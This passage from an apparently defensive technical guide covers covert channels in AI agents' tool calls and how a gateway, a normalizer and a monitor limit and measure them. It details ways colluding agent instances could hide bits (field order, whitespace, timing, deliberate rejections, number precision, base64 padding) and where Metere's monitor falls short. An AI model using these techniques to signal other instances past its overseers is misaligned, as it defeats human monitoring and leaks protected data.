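*Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) formalizes this danger. In such an attack, someone replaces a program with a version that hides information in normal-looking output. The paper models normal output as a probability distribution that depends on the program's earlier output. The attack stays hidden if a warden can't distinguish the altered output from samples of that distribution. A sorted call has only one correct form, so any change to its spelling is visible.

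When a language model is used as a normalizer, its output may depend on how the agent wrote a call as well as on what the call means. Making the model always pick its most likely token removes random sampling, but two ways of writing the same call could still produce different outputs. The model may also be a copy of the agent that sent the call. Ordinary code should therefore handle everything that has a schema. Where prose needs a model, code should normalize the text first.

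**Configurable rules.** Three on-off settings allow eight configurations. If their effects are visible, whoever changes the configuration can send 3 bits with each change. This matters if a coding agent can edit the gateway's settings. Everfox's brochure lists one principle that applies here, which is that less trusted components should not manage or influence more trusted ones. The company's appliance stops processing traffic if someone modifies its key components.

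During an update, an old and a new version of the normalizer may run side by side. If they write the same call differently and the agent can influence which one handles it, the agent can again send one hidden bit. The operator can prevent this by comparing both versions' output on recorded calls before the update, and by switching all gateways at one announced time.

### The fail-stop and cuckoo channels

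Cryptographers ran into both dangers when they tried to remove hidden messages from digital signatures. Many signature schemes need a new random number for every signature, so one message has many valid signatures, and the signer can hide information by choosing among them. As a remedy, they proposed letting the warden take part.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a protocol in which the sender proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the receiver. The warden multiplies the sender's first value by a random factor and adjusts the later answer to match. This removes any pattern the sender put into these values, and the receiver can still check the answer. The warden needs to be trusted only not to help set up a hidden channel.

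Simmons proposed a shorter protocol for signatures, which Teşeleanu (2021), in *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures*, sets out. Here p, q and g are public numbers, and Alice is the signer:

1. Alice picks a random number k′, keeps it secret and sends the warden t = g^k′ mod p. She can't change k′ afterwards without the warden noticing.
2. The warden picks a random number k″ and sends it to Alice.
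3. Alice multiplies the two numbers to get k, signs with it, and sends the warden the message and the signature. One part of the signature is r = (g^k mod p) mod q.
4. The warden calculates (t^k″ mod p) mod q. This must equal r, because raising t to the power k″ gives g^(k′k″). If it doesn't, he stops the message.

Alice has to fix k′ before she learns k″, so she can't choose r. The warden contributes randomness without learning her secret key, and the channel appears closed.

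In 1996 Desmedt showed that Alice can still signal by stopping partway. She knows r in step 3, before she sends anything. If the last bit of r isn't the one she wants, she stops and starts again with new numbers. The receiver reads the last bit of r in the signature she eventually completes. Teşeleanu calls this a fail-stop channel.

A random r ends in b chosen bits with probability 1/2^b, so Alice needs 2^b tries on average. That is 2 tries for one bit, 8 for three and 1,024 for ten. The warden sees every broken-off attempt and will become suspicious if there are many, which limits the channel to a few bits. But half of all one-bit messages succeed on the first try, so the warden sees no broken-off attempts.

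Simmons found that the warden can cheat too. After step 1 the warden knows t, so he can try different values of k″, calculating r for each, until r ends in the bits he wants. He then sends that k″ to Alice, who signs as usual and unknowingly carries his message to a third party. This is called the "cuckoo's channel", after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

The warden also needs 2^b tries on average, but he makes them in private, and Alice can notice only a delay. According to Teşeleanu, a warden with α parallel computing units can insert one bit undetected with probability 1 − 1/2^α, which is 99.9% for ten units. The signatures have the same statistical distribution as honest ones, so examining them doesn't reveal the insertion.

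Teşeleanu then examined two later signature schemes whose designers claimed to have eliminated hidden channels, and found both faults in each. In one, the warden calculates r and shows it to Alice before she has finished her part. She can stop if she dislikes the value, and he can try other values before showing her one. The later schemes have these faults even though they need six and eight messages between Alice and the warden, compared with three in Simmons's protocol. Teşeleanu recommends other protections that need less communication.

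Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, asks whether a "subliminal-free" channel is a contradiction in terms, since it may be impossible to reduce the hidden capacity to exactly zero. Desmedt conceded in 1988 that a sender can convey one bit by making the protocol halt. He didn't count it as subliminal, because the warden sees the halt and can have the sender arrested. The receiver also can't be sure who caused the halt, since an outsider could cause one by injecting a fake message. In an agent system this is only partial protection, because the receiver may have acted on the bit before the operator shuts the agent down.

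Alternatively, the warden can check signatures without helping to make them. He then has no random number to choose, so he can't use the cuckoo's channel. *Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* proposes this for a family of widely used schemes whose hidden channels range from a few bits to about 256 bits per signature, and the proposal eliminates the large channel. Research on active intermediaries has also continued. *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum world* (Niot, 2025) extends protocols in which a "reverse firewall", a third party that nobody has to trust, restores security after an attacker has tampered with the software.

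### What the precedent means for a gateway

Both faults need a random value that one party can see and replace before it becomes final. For example, if reports get random file names, an agent that can delete a report and save it again can keep trying for the name it wants. With a limit of n tries, the probability of getting b chosen bits at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/2^b)^n. Three tries give the agent one chosen bit in 87.5% of cases, three bits in 33% and ten bits in 0.3%. A limit on retries therefore prevents long messages but not short ones. Fixing the name before the first attempt and keeping it for every retry is better.

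The precedent also applies to the cryptographic seal that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend for canonical calls. If the gateway used a signature scheme with a hidden channel of 256 bits, the seal could carry about 46 times as much as the arguments of `save_report`. A message authentication code avoids this because software calculates it from the message and a shared key, and the same message and key always give the same result. Any component with the key can recalculate it.

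These rules combine into one procedure:

1. The gateway notes the time of arrival and stores the raw call in a log closed to agents.
2. It starts the normalizer in a fresh process and gives it only the raw call and the published rules. The normalizer uses no random numbers or secret keys and remembers nothing about earlier calls.
3. The normalizer returns either canonical text or a failure.
4. A separate program checks the canonical text.
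5. At a fixed interval after arrival, the gateway releases either the canonical call or the generic error.
6. A counter outside the normalizer allows two retries per call. At the third rejection in a session, it ends the session and alerts a person.

Keeping secrets out of step 2 lets anyone with the raw call and the rules rerun the normalizer and compare the result. If the output depended on a secret key, only the key's holders could do that, and a reviewer would have to trust them. The seal comes after the normalizer and needs a key, so it belongs in a separate component.

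The last step conflicts with the rule against memory, because the counter stores a record of earlier failures. A gateway can't limit retries without memory, but keeping the counter outside the normalizer limits its effects. The counter's only visible action is to refuse further attempts, and the earlier figure of 22.1 bits for 300 single-attempt calls already includes the session ending.

### Checking the normalizer independently

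A bug or a hidden change in the normalizer could break any of these rules. The Snowden revelations of 2013 prompted cryptographers to design schemes that stay secure even if an adversary has tampered with the software. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles*, by Bemmann, Berndt and Chen, is part of this research. A gateway designer can get some of the same protection from either of two simpler methods.

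One safeguard is to have two teams each write a normalizer from the same specification. The gateway runs both on every call and releases the output only if the two outputs match byte for byte. If one normalizer adds a space or changes `md` to `txt`, the comparison fails. The method works only with deterministic normalizers, because the outputs of two that made their own random choices would almost never match.

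The comparison misses any mistake that both programs make, and shared mistakes are likely if the programs use the same JSON library. Two implementations written by copies of the same AI model shouldn't count as independent either. A compromised normalizer can still cause a mismatch on purpose, which makes the gateway reject the call. By choosing whether to trigger a rejection, it can signal one bit per call until the counter ends the session.

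The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed the **transform, then verify** method for importing files into sensitive networks. Complex software has to read these files, and an attacker may be able to take it over with a malicious one. The method therefore uses one component to transform the data into a simple format and another, simple enough to trust, to verify the result. Glasswall, a company that builds such systems, transforms the data in software and verifies it on a programmable chip.

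Everfox's appliance adds a third stage. A server on the source side extracts the useful information from a file and writes it into a simple data structure. A hardware device verifies this structure, and a server on the other side builds a new file from it. The extraction and building software discards whatever it can't extract, much as a normalizer removes spacing without interpreting it. Everfox notes that the software doesn't try to detect malicious content or smuggled data.

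For a tool call, the verifier can be very small. It doesn't need a JSON parser, because it accepts only canonical text. One pattern covers the finished `save_report`:

```
^\{"content_id":"c104","format":"(md|txt)","language":"(en|de|fr|es)","notify":(true|false),"priority":"(low|normal|high)"\}$
```

The pattern matches 48 strings, one for each meaning. The software must match the pattern against the whole text. In some programming languages, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a compromised normalizer could send one bit by adding or omitting that line break.

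The verifier can't detect whether the normalizer changed the agent's meaning. If the agent wrote `low` and the normalizer wrote `high`, the result still matches the pattern. A compromised normalizer could therefore output any of the 48 strings and send up to 5.58 bits per call. In general, a verifier that checks only the output limits the normalizer to log₂ N bits per call, where N is the number of strings the verifier accepts. Detecting a change of meaning requires comparing the output with the original call, as the second implementation does. A cautious designer can use both methods, since both add little overhead for short calls.

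The NCSC has since revised its advice on moving data between networks. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports new guidance in May 2026, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* says the NCSC is retiring the original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. The new approach is a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones of different trust. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) stresses that this is more than a single appliance between two networks. The same is true of a tool-call gateway, because its protection also depends on who can read the logs and change the settings.

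### When parsers disagree

The normalizer, the verifier, the tool and the log viewer may each interpret the same call. If they interpret its text differently, the AI can regain a choice that the designer thought the format had removed.

Large numbers, for example, can carry a hidden signal if the normalizer stores whole numbers exactly but the tool uses double precision. Between 2⁶⁰ and 2⁶¹, double-precision numbers are 256 apart, so about 256 different whole numbers in the call become the same number in the tool. The tool does the same thing for all of them, but the log records which one the agent wrote. The field can therefore carry about 8 bits, even though every call is canonical by the normalizer's rules. To prevent this, designers can limit the field to numbers that all the programs represent exactly, or store it as a string throughout.

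Encoded data inside a string causes a similar problem. Base64 writes a single byte as two characters, which hold 12 bits, so four bits are spare. A strict decoder requires them to be zero, but a lenient one ignores them and accepts 16 spellings of the same byte. If the tool's decoder is lenient and the normalizer copies the string unchanged, the spare bits reach the log.

NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers industrial control systems, uses base64 to show how a check can be too shallow. A basic check might examine the length or format of the encoded string, but a more robust one decodes it and checks the data inside. The NCSC's aim is to keep out malicious data. To remove hidden signals, the gateway also has to re-encode the data and forward its own version.

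The normalizer and the tool can also differ in which calls they accept. If the normalizer accepts a character that the tool rejects, the agent can trigger an error after the gateway's checks. If the tool's error message is specific and appears in a shared log, it reopens the channel that the generic error had closed. The gateway should therefore replace the tool's errors with generic ones too.

Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* draws lessons from a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It recommends modeling a data format down to the exact bytes and automatically generating the parser, the software that reads the format, from that model. If the normalizer, verifier and tool all use parsers generated from one model, they are much less likely to interpret the same input differently.

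This advice is compatible with the case for independent implementations if the working parsers come from one model and a separately written normalizer is used only for comparison. The two seem to conflict because an error in the generator would appear in every parser it produced. The separate normalizer can reveal such shared errors, while agreement among the generated parsers keeps the tool from misreading calls.

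### Vague errors and honest agents

The generic error rule will burden honest agents the most. Suppose one of the five fields in a call is wrong, each with equal probability, and the agent learns only that the call failed. If it corrects one field at a time and has two retries, it will fix the call in two cases out of five and run out of attempts in the other three. If the error named the field, the first retry would usually succeed.

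The NCSC's older principles, as Everfox lists them, also favor informing users, who should get feedback on processing and know when a transformation has affected their content. Everfox lets the operator decide how much a user learns after a policy violation. A gateway can meet the principle about transformations by returning the canonical call to the agent, which shows every change without a separate message.

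The operator can reduce the loss of feedback by giving the agent a private copy of the normalizer and the schema checks, since the normalizer contains no secrets. The agent tests a draft there, gets a detailed error, corrects the draft and submits only the finished call. The agent learns nothing about other agents from the test results, which depend only on the draft and the published rules. This works as long as other instances can't see or count the tests and pacing hides the time they take.

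Private testing also makes the stop rule more reasonable. An agent that can check its calls in advance has little reason to submit an invalid one, so three rejections in a session deserve a person's attention. However, an attacker could still halt an honest agent's work by planting misleading instructions in a web page that cause it to fail three times. The operator has to decide whether an interruption or leaking a few extra bits would do more damage. For a background agent that prepares reports, stopping is probably safer.

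### The case for a warden that changes its rules

A deterministic normalizer with public rules is also easy to study. In *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*, Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues (2018) object to fixed wardens because two parties communicating covertly can first find out which hiding methods get past the warden and then use one of those. They propose a dynamic warden, which switches to a new random selection of its rules at regular intervals. In their experiments, hidden transmissions took longer to complete with the dynamic warden than with a fixed one at a similar processor load.

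Applying a random selection of rules suits network traffic, where applying every rule to every packet may take too long. Spelling rules for tool calls take little time to run, so a gateway can apply all of them to every call. Switching them on and off would only weaken them. If sorting were active for a random half of the calls, and the receiver could tell which half, the order of five fields could still carry 6.91 / 2 = 3.45 bits per call on average, whereas permanent sorting reduces this to zero. Random selection also adds a choice that somebody could abuse, and it prevents a byte-for-byte comparison with a second implementation unless both use the same selection.

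Mazurczyk and colleagues have a stronger case for content such as prose, where no complete set of rules exists. A sender that knows exactly how a fixed paraphraser behaves can look for signals that survive it, and unpredictable changes make that harder. The operator could vary how it paraphrases prose and keep fixed rules for the structured fields. Randomness is also useful for choosing which calls a person examines, provided no AI instance can see the selection.

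## Testing what is left and deciding whether it is acceptable

Rules for schemas, normalizers and timing describe how a gateway should behave, but its actual behavior depends on its code, libraries and settings. The operator therefore has to test it. In operating-system security, Gligor allows developers to estimate a channel's size by calculation before they add defenses, but requires them to measure it afterward.

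### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test sends the gateway many spellings of one call and checks that the results are byte-for-byte identical. For the finished `save_report`, the test program starts with the 48 permitted combinations of values. The five fields can appear in 5! = 120 orders, so 48 × 120 = 5,760 calls cover every order of every combination, and a computer can run them all. Optional single spaces in 20 places raise the number to about 6 billion, so the program has to sample spacings and escapes at random.

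The program also has to check that the 48 meanings produce 48 different outputs, because a gateway that turned every call into the same text would pass the first check. It then sends each output through the normalizer again, which should leave the output unchanged.

If m randomly chosen spellings all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/m of all spellings would fail. With 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%. But a sender doesn't choose spellings at random. If one spelling in a million gets through unchanged, an agent that finds it can use it in every call. Testers should therefore add unusual cases by hand, such as the longest permitted call, a line break at the end, and an escape in a field name.

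A mutation test finds choices that nobody listed. A program changes random bytes in a valid call and submits the result to the gateway, which should release either one of the 48 canonical strings or the generic error. Any other output is a fault.

Both tests should compare everything that other instances can observe, including log entries, errors and release times. A test that compares only the forwarded text would miss a gateway that writes the original call to a shared log.

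### Counting the calls that remain

The next step is to count the calls the deployed schema accepts. For `save_report`, a program can list all 48. A higher number means part of the schema is looser than the designer intended, such as a field that also accepts `null`. If the list would be too long, the program can count the strings a pattern accepts without listing them.

The tester then repeats the count for the task that leaves the most choices open. If only the priority is open, three calls remain possible, so the contents of one call can carry at most 1.58 bits. The tester needs separate allowances for timing, rejections and the choice to call at all.

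### Trials with a known sender and receiver

The tester builds a sender and a receiver that share a code, gives the sender random bits, passes its calls through the gateway, and records what the receiver reads. The tester builds a separate pair for each choice on the reviewer's list and first runs every pair with the defenses off. If the receiver can't read the bits in that run, the pair doesn't work, and recovering no bits with the defenses on wouldn't show that the defenses are effective.

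A trial gives a lower limit on capacity, because a better pair might send more. If this limit matches the count, as it should for the priority field, the tester knows the capacity. For prose, the two figures can be far apart, and the true capacity could be anywhere between them.

For prose, testers should also let copies of a capable model practice passing hidden signals through the gateway before taking measurements. Dineen and colleagues found that pairs of models can adapt to a paraphraser.

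These trials measure the channel but don't show whether the deployed agents use it. An operator might try to find out by posing as a receiver. Schroeder de Witt warns that this stops working once agents can authenticate their hidden messages, because the operator can no longer pass as a partner. An agent that doesn't respond to such a test may still be signaling to others.

A gateway needs to be tested both in quiet conditions and in normal operation. To find the worst case, Gligor assumes a channel without noise, with no other programs running and no time lost on synchronization. The current US federal catalog of security controls also asks for measurements in normal operation, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*. The guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(3) Measure Bandwidth In Operational Environments* explains that these results may differ significantly from those in a laboratory. The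 quiet test gives the upper limit on bandwidth, and the operational test can expose mistakes such as a log reader that nobody had listed.

### Turning trials into bits

Let X be the bit that the sender sends and Y the bit that the receiver reads. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of values. The total ranges from 0, if X and Y are unrelated, to 1, if the receiver always reads correctly and both bits are equally likely.

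Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials, and the estimate tends to be too high because chance patterns look like a connection. Metere uses the Miller-Madow correction, which subtracts

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2).

Here r is the number of different values sent, c is the number of different values read, and N is the number of samples. A negative result counts as zero. The table applies the formula to three invented trials of 200 bits each.

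| Sent 0: read as 0 / 1 | Sent 1: read as 0 / 1 | First estimate | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 0.2781 | 0.0036 | 0.2745 |
| 53 / 47 | 47 / 53 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| 104 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each correct pairing has a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.25 if the bits were unrelated. It therefore contributes 0.4 × log₂ 1.6 = 0.271 bits. Each wrong pairing contributes 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.132 bits. The two correct and two wrong pairings add up to 0.278 bits.

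The last row shows why the tester shouldn't calculate capacity from accuracy alone. The receiver read 0 every time, so it learned nothing, but it was right in 104 of 200 cases. For that 52% accuracy, the usual formula for a symmetric channel gives 0.0012 bits. Metere rejects this shortcut because it almost never gives exactly zero for a closed channel.

The correction removes the average error, but chance can still skew the result of a single test. If a receiver is right in exactly half of 200 trials, its true accuracy could still be about 57%, which corresponds to 0.014 bits per call. At 1,000 calls a day, a channel that looked closed could carry 14 bits a day. With 20,000 trials, that figure falls to 0.14 bits a day. Testing should use more trials when smaller leaks matter.

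A test that sends equal numbers of zeros and ones may also understate the capacity, which depends on the best choice of sending frequencies. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a database update that goes ahead only if every user agrees, so one user can always block it but can't force it through. Similarly, an agent can always make a gateway reject a call, but a valid call may fail for other reasons. If half of all valid calls failed, equal frequencies would carry 0.311 bits per call and the best frequencies 0.322. The difference is small here but easy to check.

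### Metere's monitor

Metere applied this measurement to a monitor for an agent's outgoing messages. All outgoing text passes through one point and then through a series of stages. Each stage can let the text pass, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. Rewrites build on each other, delays add up, and a single cancellation is final. If an enforcing stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

| Stage | What it does | Default mode in the tests |
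|---|---|---|
| Canonicalizer | Removes invisible characters, merges look-alike letters, and standardizes Unicode, whitespace and JSON key order | Enforces |
| Taint tracker | Blocks credentials and data marked as sensitive | Enforces |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how many hidden bits a text could carry | Only records |
| Replay sentinel | Flags repeated messages with cosmetic changes | Only records |
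| Noise injector | Reduces runs of spaces and punctuation | Only records |
| Semantic scrambler | Replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive forms with one standard choice | Only records |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the text under a fixed prompt | Only records |
| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay | Only records |
| Behavioral stage | Limits rate and volume, and rounds or paces release times | Only records |
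| Cover traffic | Sends filler messages | Off |

The canonicalizer runs first so that the later stages get standard text. The scanner examines the message before the lossy stages change it, and the timing stage comes last because it depends on whether the message is sent. An operator runs only one of the two wording scramblers. If the model behind the LLM scrambler is unavailable, the text goes through without rephrasing, so an operator who relies on that stage needs a separate rule for outages.

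Metere wrote a working sender and receiver for each hiding method and ran 20 trials for each combination of method and mode. Each trial used a new random secret. The table gives the reduction in mutual information per bit sent.

| Where the bits are hidden | Default mode | Full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width and tag characters | 100% | 100% |
| Variation selectors, another kind of invisible character | 100% | 100% |
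| Characters that control text direction | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| JSON key order | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Number of punctuation marks | 0% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 text | 0% | 100% |
| Intervals between messages | Not applied | 100% |

Both the default mode and full enforcement closed the key-order channel, which supports sorting fields from the first day. Whitespace carried its full message in the default mode but nothing under full enforcement. The default mode flagged every text channel in every trial, but Metere reports no test on ordinary messages, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

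Rounding the release times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, and releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it. If each interval could carry one bit before rounding, the remaining fifth would carry about 200 bits over 1,000 calls.

In a separate test, senders hid bits in wording alone, with 40 trials for each of four methods. Without a defense, the receivers decoded almost all of the bits. With the semantic scrambler, they were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

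### How far these results reach

A reduction of 100% means that one particular receiver learned nothing, but a different receiver may still recover the message. In Metere's image tests, rounding each color value to 128 levels left a receiver that read the lowest bit guessing, but one that read the next bit still got everything right. Rounding to 64 levels stopped both receivers. Metere acknowledges that a sender could then move up another bit and get through again.

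The image tests also included defenses that treated only part of the data. If a share u is left untreated, the receiver is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5u. For u = 0.5, this formula gives 75%, and Metere measured 75.5%. If a gateway misses 10% of calls, the formula gives 55%, which means the receiver gets 0.007 bits per call. But a receiver that can tell which calls the gateway missed gets 0.1 bits per call, about 14 times as much. Test receivers should therefore have all the information that a real one could have.

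Metere's description of the canonicalizer doesn't fully agree with the results. Metere lists whitespace among the canonicalizer's tasks, and an example shows it removing extra spaces. The canonicalizer enforces its changes by default, yet the default result for whitespace is 0%, which means the channel stays fully open. Metere attributes that result to the noise injector, which only records by default. An operator who trusted the description would wrongly assume that the default mode closes the whitespace channel.

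The paper also lists message size as a hiding place but gives no result for it. Metere says the average covers eleven channels, but the table has only ten rows. The nine default figures in the table average 55.6%, while the paper gives 60.2%, so the paper's average must include something the table leaves out. The paper doesn't state the length of the secrets either, so a reader can't calculate N or the smallest leak the trials could detect.

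The monitor examines message text. According to Metere, structured blocks and the metadata around a message need their own control points, so the figures don't apply directly to a gateway for tool calls. Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the monitor, and the same person wrote both the attacks and the defense, which is a reason to repeat the tests with senders written by someone else.

The most useful part is the method, which produces a number that others can challenge by adding a sender. For `save_report`, though, a percentage would be the wrong unit. The normalizer doesn't reduce the choice of priority at all, so the result would be an alarming "0% reduction" whether the field had two values or two million. Metere uses a better unit for one image channel, where a sender can hide bits in an image's average brightness. Removing all differences in brightness would ruin the images, so the monitor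 rounds the average to eight levels, and Metere reports a limit of 3 bits per image. The equivalent figure for the priority field is 1.58 bits per call.

### Setting a budget

A budget is the most information that the operator is willing to let through. The US Department of Defense (1985), in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a manual known as the Orange Book, gave fixed thresholds for systems that handled classified data:

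| Rate of the channel | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High, because many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most applications |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit its use where possible |

Gligor later summarized the advice for channels below 0.1 bits per second as a "don't care" policy, but noted that no specific policy justified the numbers. The current US control sets no general threshold, and CSF Tools shows that each organization has to fill in its own value.

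In the `save_report` example, a channel below a fixed threshold can still leak encryption keys. If the priority is open and the agent makes 1,000 calls a day, the field can carry 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits a day. That is about 0.018 bits per second, less than a fifth of the "don't care" level, but enough for twelve 128-bit keys a day. If the calls are evenly spaced, the first key would be out after 81 calls, or about two hours.

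The value of the data is a better starting point than the speed of the channel for deciding whether a leak is acceptable. Gligor compares two systems. One processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, so even that rate might be tolerable. The other system creates 64-bit keys that remain valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, and Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

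For an agent, the operator can work out the budget as follows:

1. List the secrets that the agent can read, with their size and the time for which they stay valuable.
2. Decide how much of each secret could leak without serious damage.
3. Add up everything that the agent can send in that time, through all channels and to all receivers that might cooperate.
4. If the total exceeds the budget, remove choices, allow fewer visible calls, or take the secret away from the agent.

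Suppose the agent can read a 128-bit key that stays valid for a day. A receiver that learns 28 bits still has to guess the other 100, which is infeasible. A budget of 28 bits allows 17 calls with an open priority, far fewer than 1,000. Replacing the key every hour would help, but the agent could still send about 66 bits in that hour. A better option would be to set the priority by a fixed rule, or to have the runtime add the key to requests so that the agent never sees it.

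The gateway can enforce a budget while the agent works. Metere's monitor keeps a token bucket for each destination. Each message uses one token for every hidden bit it might carry, and the bucket refills at a fixed rate. When the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels the message. The operator also has to count the tokens in the bucket at the start, because a bucket that starts full at 28 bits and gains 28 a day allows 56 on the first day. Separate buckets for five destinations allow five times the budget if the receivers can combine what they read.

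A limit on the average rate doesn't protect a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel in which the first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, but it still delivers four bits without error in 15 units. A gateway that doubles the waiting time after each rejected call would create the same pattern.

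Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, which specifies the length of message that may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a related distinction between systems that fail when a small, fixed amount of information leaks and systems that fail only when the leak continues at a high enough rate. An agent with access to both a password and a large database needs a limit on the total amount leaked to protect the password and a limit on the leak rate to protect the database.

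### One bit for the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt objects that limiting information does not necessarily limit harm, because a strategic agent can use a small channel to send the most damaging fact. If one question stands out to both sender and receiver, both expect the hidden signal to answer it, so they need no message to agree on the question. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit, so cutting its capacity from 1,000 bits to 10 may not reduce the damage.

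A bound on information does not imply a bound on harm, because the sender selects which information to keep based on its consequences. This selection could be seen as only data compression, which ordinary capacity limits already allow for, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that the bound on information still holds.

A capacity limit still bounds harm if at least one of Schroeder de Witt's three conditions holds, but none is easy to establish for `save_report`. The first is that the sender isn't strategic, but a capable agent can reason strategically. The second is that the two sides lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact. Using different models for the agent and for the instances that see its calls reduces that common ground, but Tan and colleagues found that mixed groups still coordinated to some extent. The third is that the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the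 most harmful fact, which is a very strict limit when that entropy is low. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and whether someone has a diagnosis that applies to one person in a hundred has only 0.08 bits. One open priority field can carry more than either amount in a single call.

Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual. He reports no experiment of his own, but cites studies in which language models settled on the same obvious options, and describes some of the evidence as preliminary. The weakest part of the argument is probably that the sender and receiver must agree on one fact. If an agent handles a thousand loan applications, a single bit is of little use unless the receiver knows which applicant it concerns. But the file that carries the signal may identify the applicant, so a designer shouldn't count on the receiver not knowing.

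The best reply is that many secrets are large. Where the harm is spread over many bits, Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity reduction often suffices. At 1,585 bits a day, the difference is enormous:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | At most 1 | One call |
| Encryption key | 128 | About 2 hours |
| Customer database | 10 million | 17 years |
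| Model weights of one terabyte | 8 trillion | 14 million years |

The rate limit is a good defense against bulk theft of the weights or the database, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking a selected fact, such as the most embarrassing customer record, which might take less than a day.

For small facts, the designer has to close the channel, keep the fact from the agent, or limit what a receiver can do with it. Closing the channel completely is rarely possible, because an agent can still signal by making or not making a call. Limiting the receiver often works better. If an AI reviewer can't approve code without a separate human check, a one-bit signal to let a change pass does less damage. Limiting the receiver doesn't help when the disclosure itself is the harm, as with a medical diagnosis. In that case, the agent shouldn't see the fact unless its task requires it.

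### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should ask for evidence on each point. The passing results below are for the finished `save_report`.

| Check | Evidence that it passes |
|---|---|
| Receivers | A list of all AI instances that can see the call, its effects, its errors or its logs, taken from the actual access permissions |
| Free choices | A list with the size of each choice and the component that makes it |
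| Equivalence | All 5,760 orderings and a large sample of other spellings produce exactly 48 outputs |
| Mutations | Damaged calls produce only a canonical call or the generic error |
| Count | The deployed schema admits 48 calls, or 3 for the most open task |
| Control runs | With the defenses off, every test receiver can read its sender's bits |
| Trials | The corrected mutual information, the number of samples, and the largest leak that the samples can't rule out |
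| Adaptation | Copies of a capable model have practiced against the defenses |
| Large secrets | The total over all channels and receivers stays within the budget while the secret remains valuable |
| Small facts | A reason why the agent needs each sensitive fact, and a limit on what a receiver can do with it |
| Approval | A named person has accepted the remaining bits in writing |

The reviewer shouldn't approve a schema, however strict, until it has been tested on the deployed gateway, or accept a trial result of zero without a working control run. The reviewer also needs a count of the choices the format still allows, because a decoder can score zero while choices of meaning remain, as in Tailor's comparison of defenses.

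### When to test again

An approval applies to the system that the reviewer examined. A US manual for defense contractors, quoted in the Orange Book, required written approval before a system could process classified data. It required a new approval after major changes, including changes to hardware, to security-related software, to people's access and to audit procedures. A tool-call gateway needs a similar list:

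| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new model may coordinate better or write calls that the old one never wrote | Trials with practice, and equivalence tests on the new model's calls |
| Schema | A new field or value adds choices | Count, equivalence tests and trials for the changed fields |
| Parser, grammar library or normalizer | The new version may accept or write some calls differently | Equivalence and mutation tests |
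| New tool | It may do the same job as an existing tool or make other effects visible | The full checklist |
| New reader of files or logs | Another instance may see what was private before | List of receivers, and trials from the new position |
| New data for the agent | A more valuable secret may need a smaller budget | Budget and small facts |

The results for prose depend on the model, and a provider may update a hosted model without changing the name customers use. The operator should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. The equivalence tests take little computing time, so the operator can run them every day and stop the gateway if any output changes.
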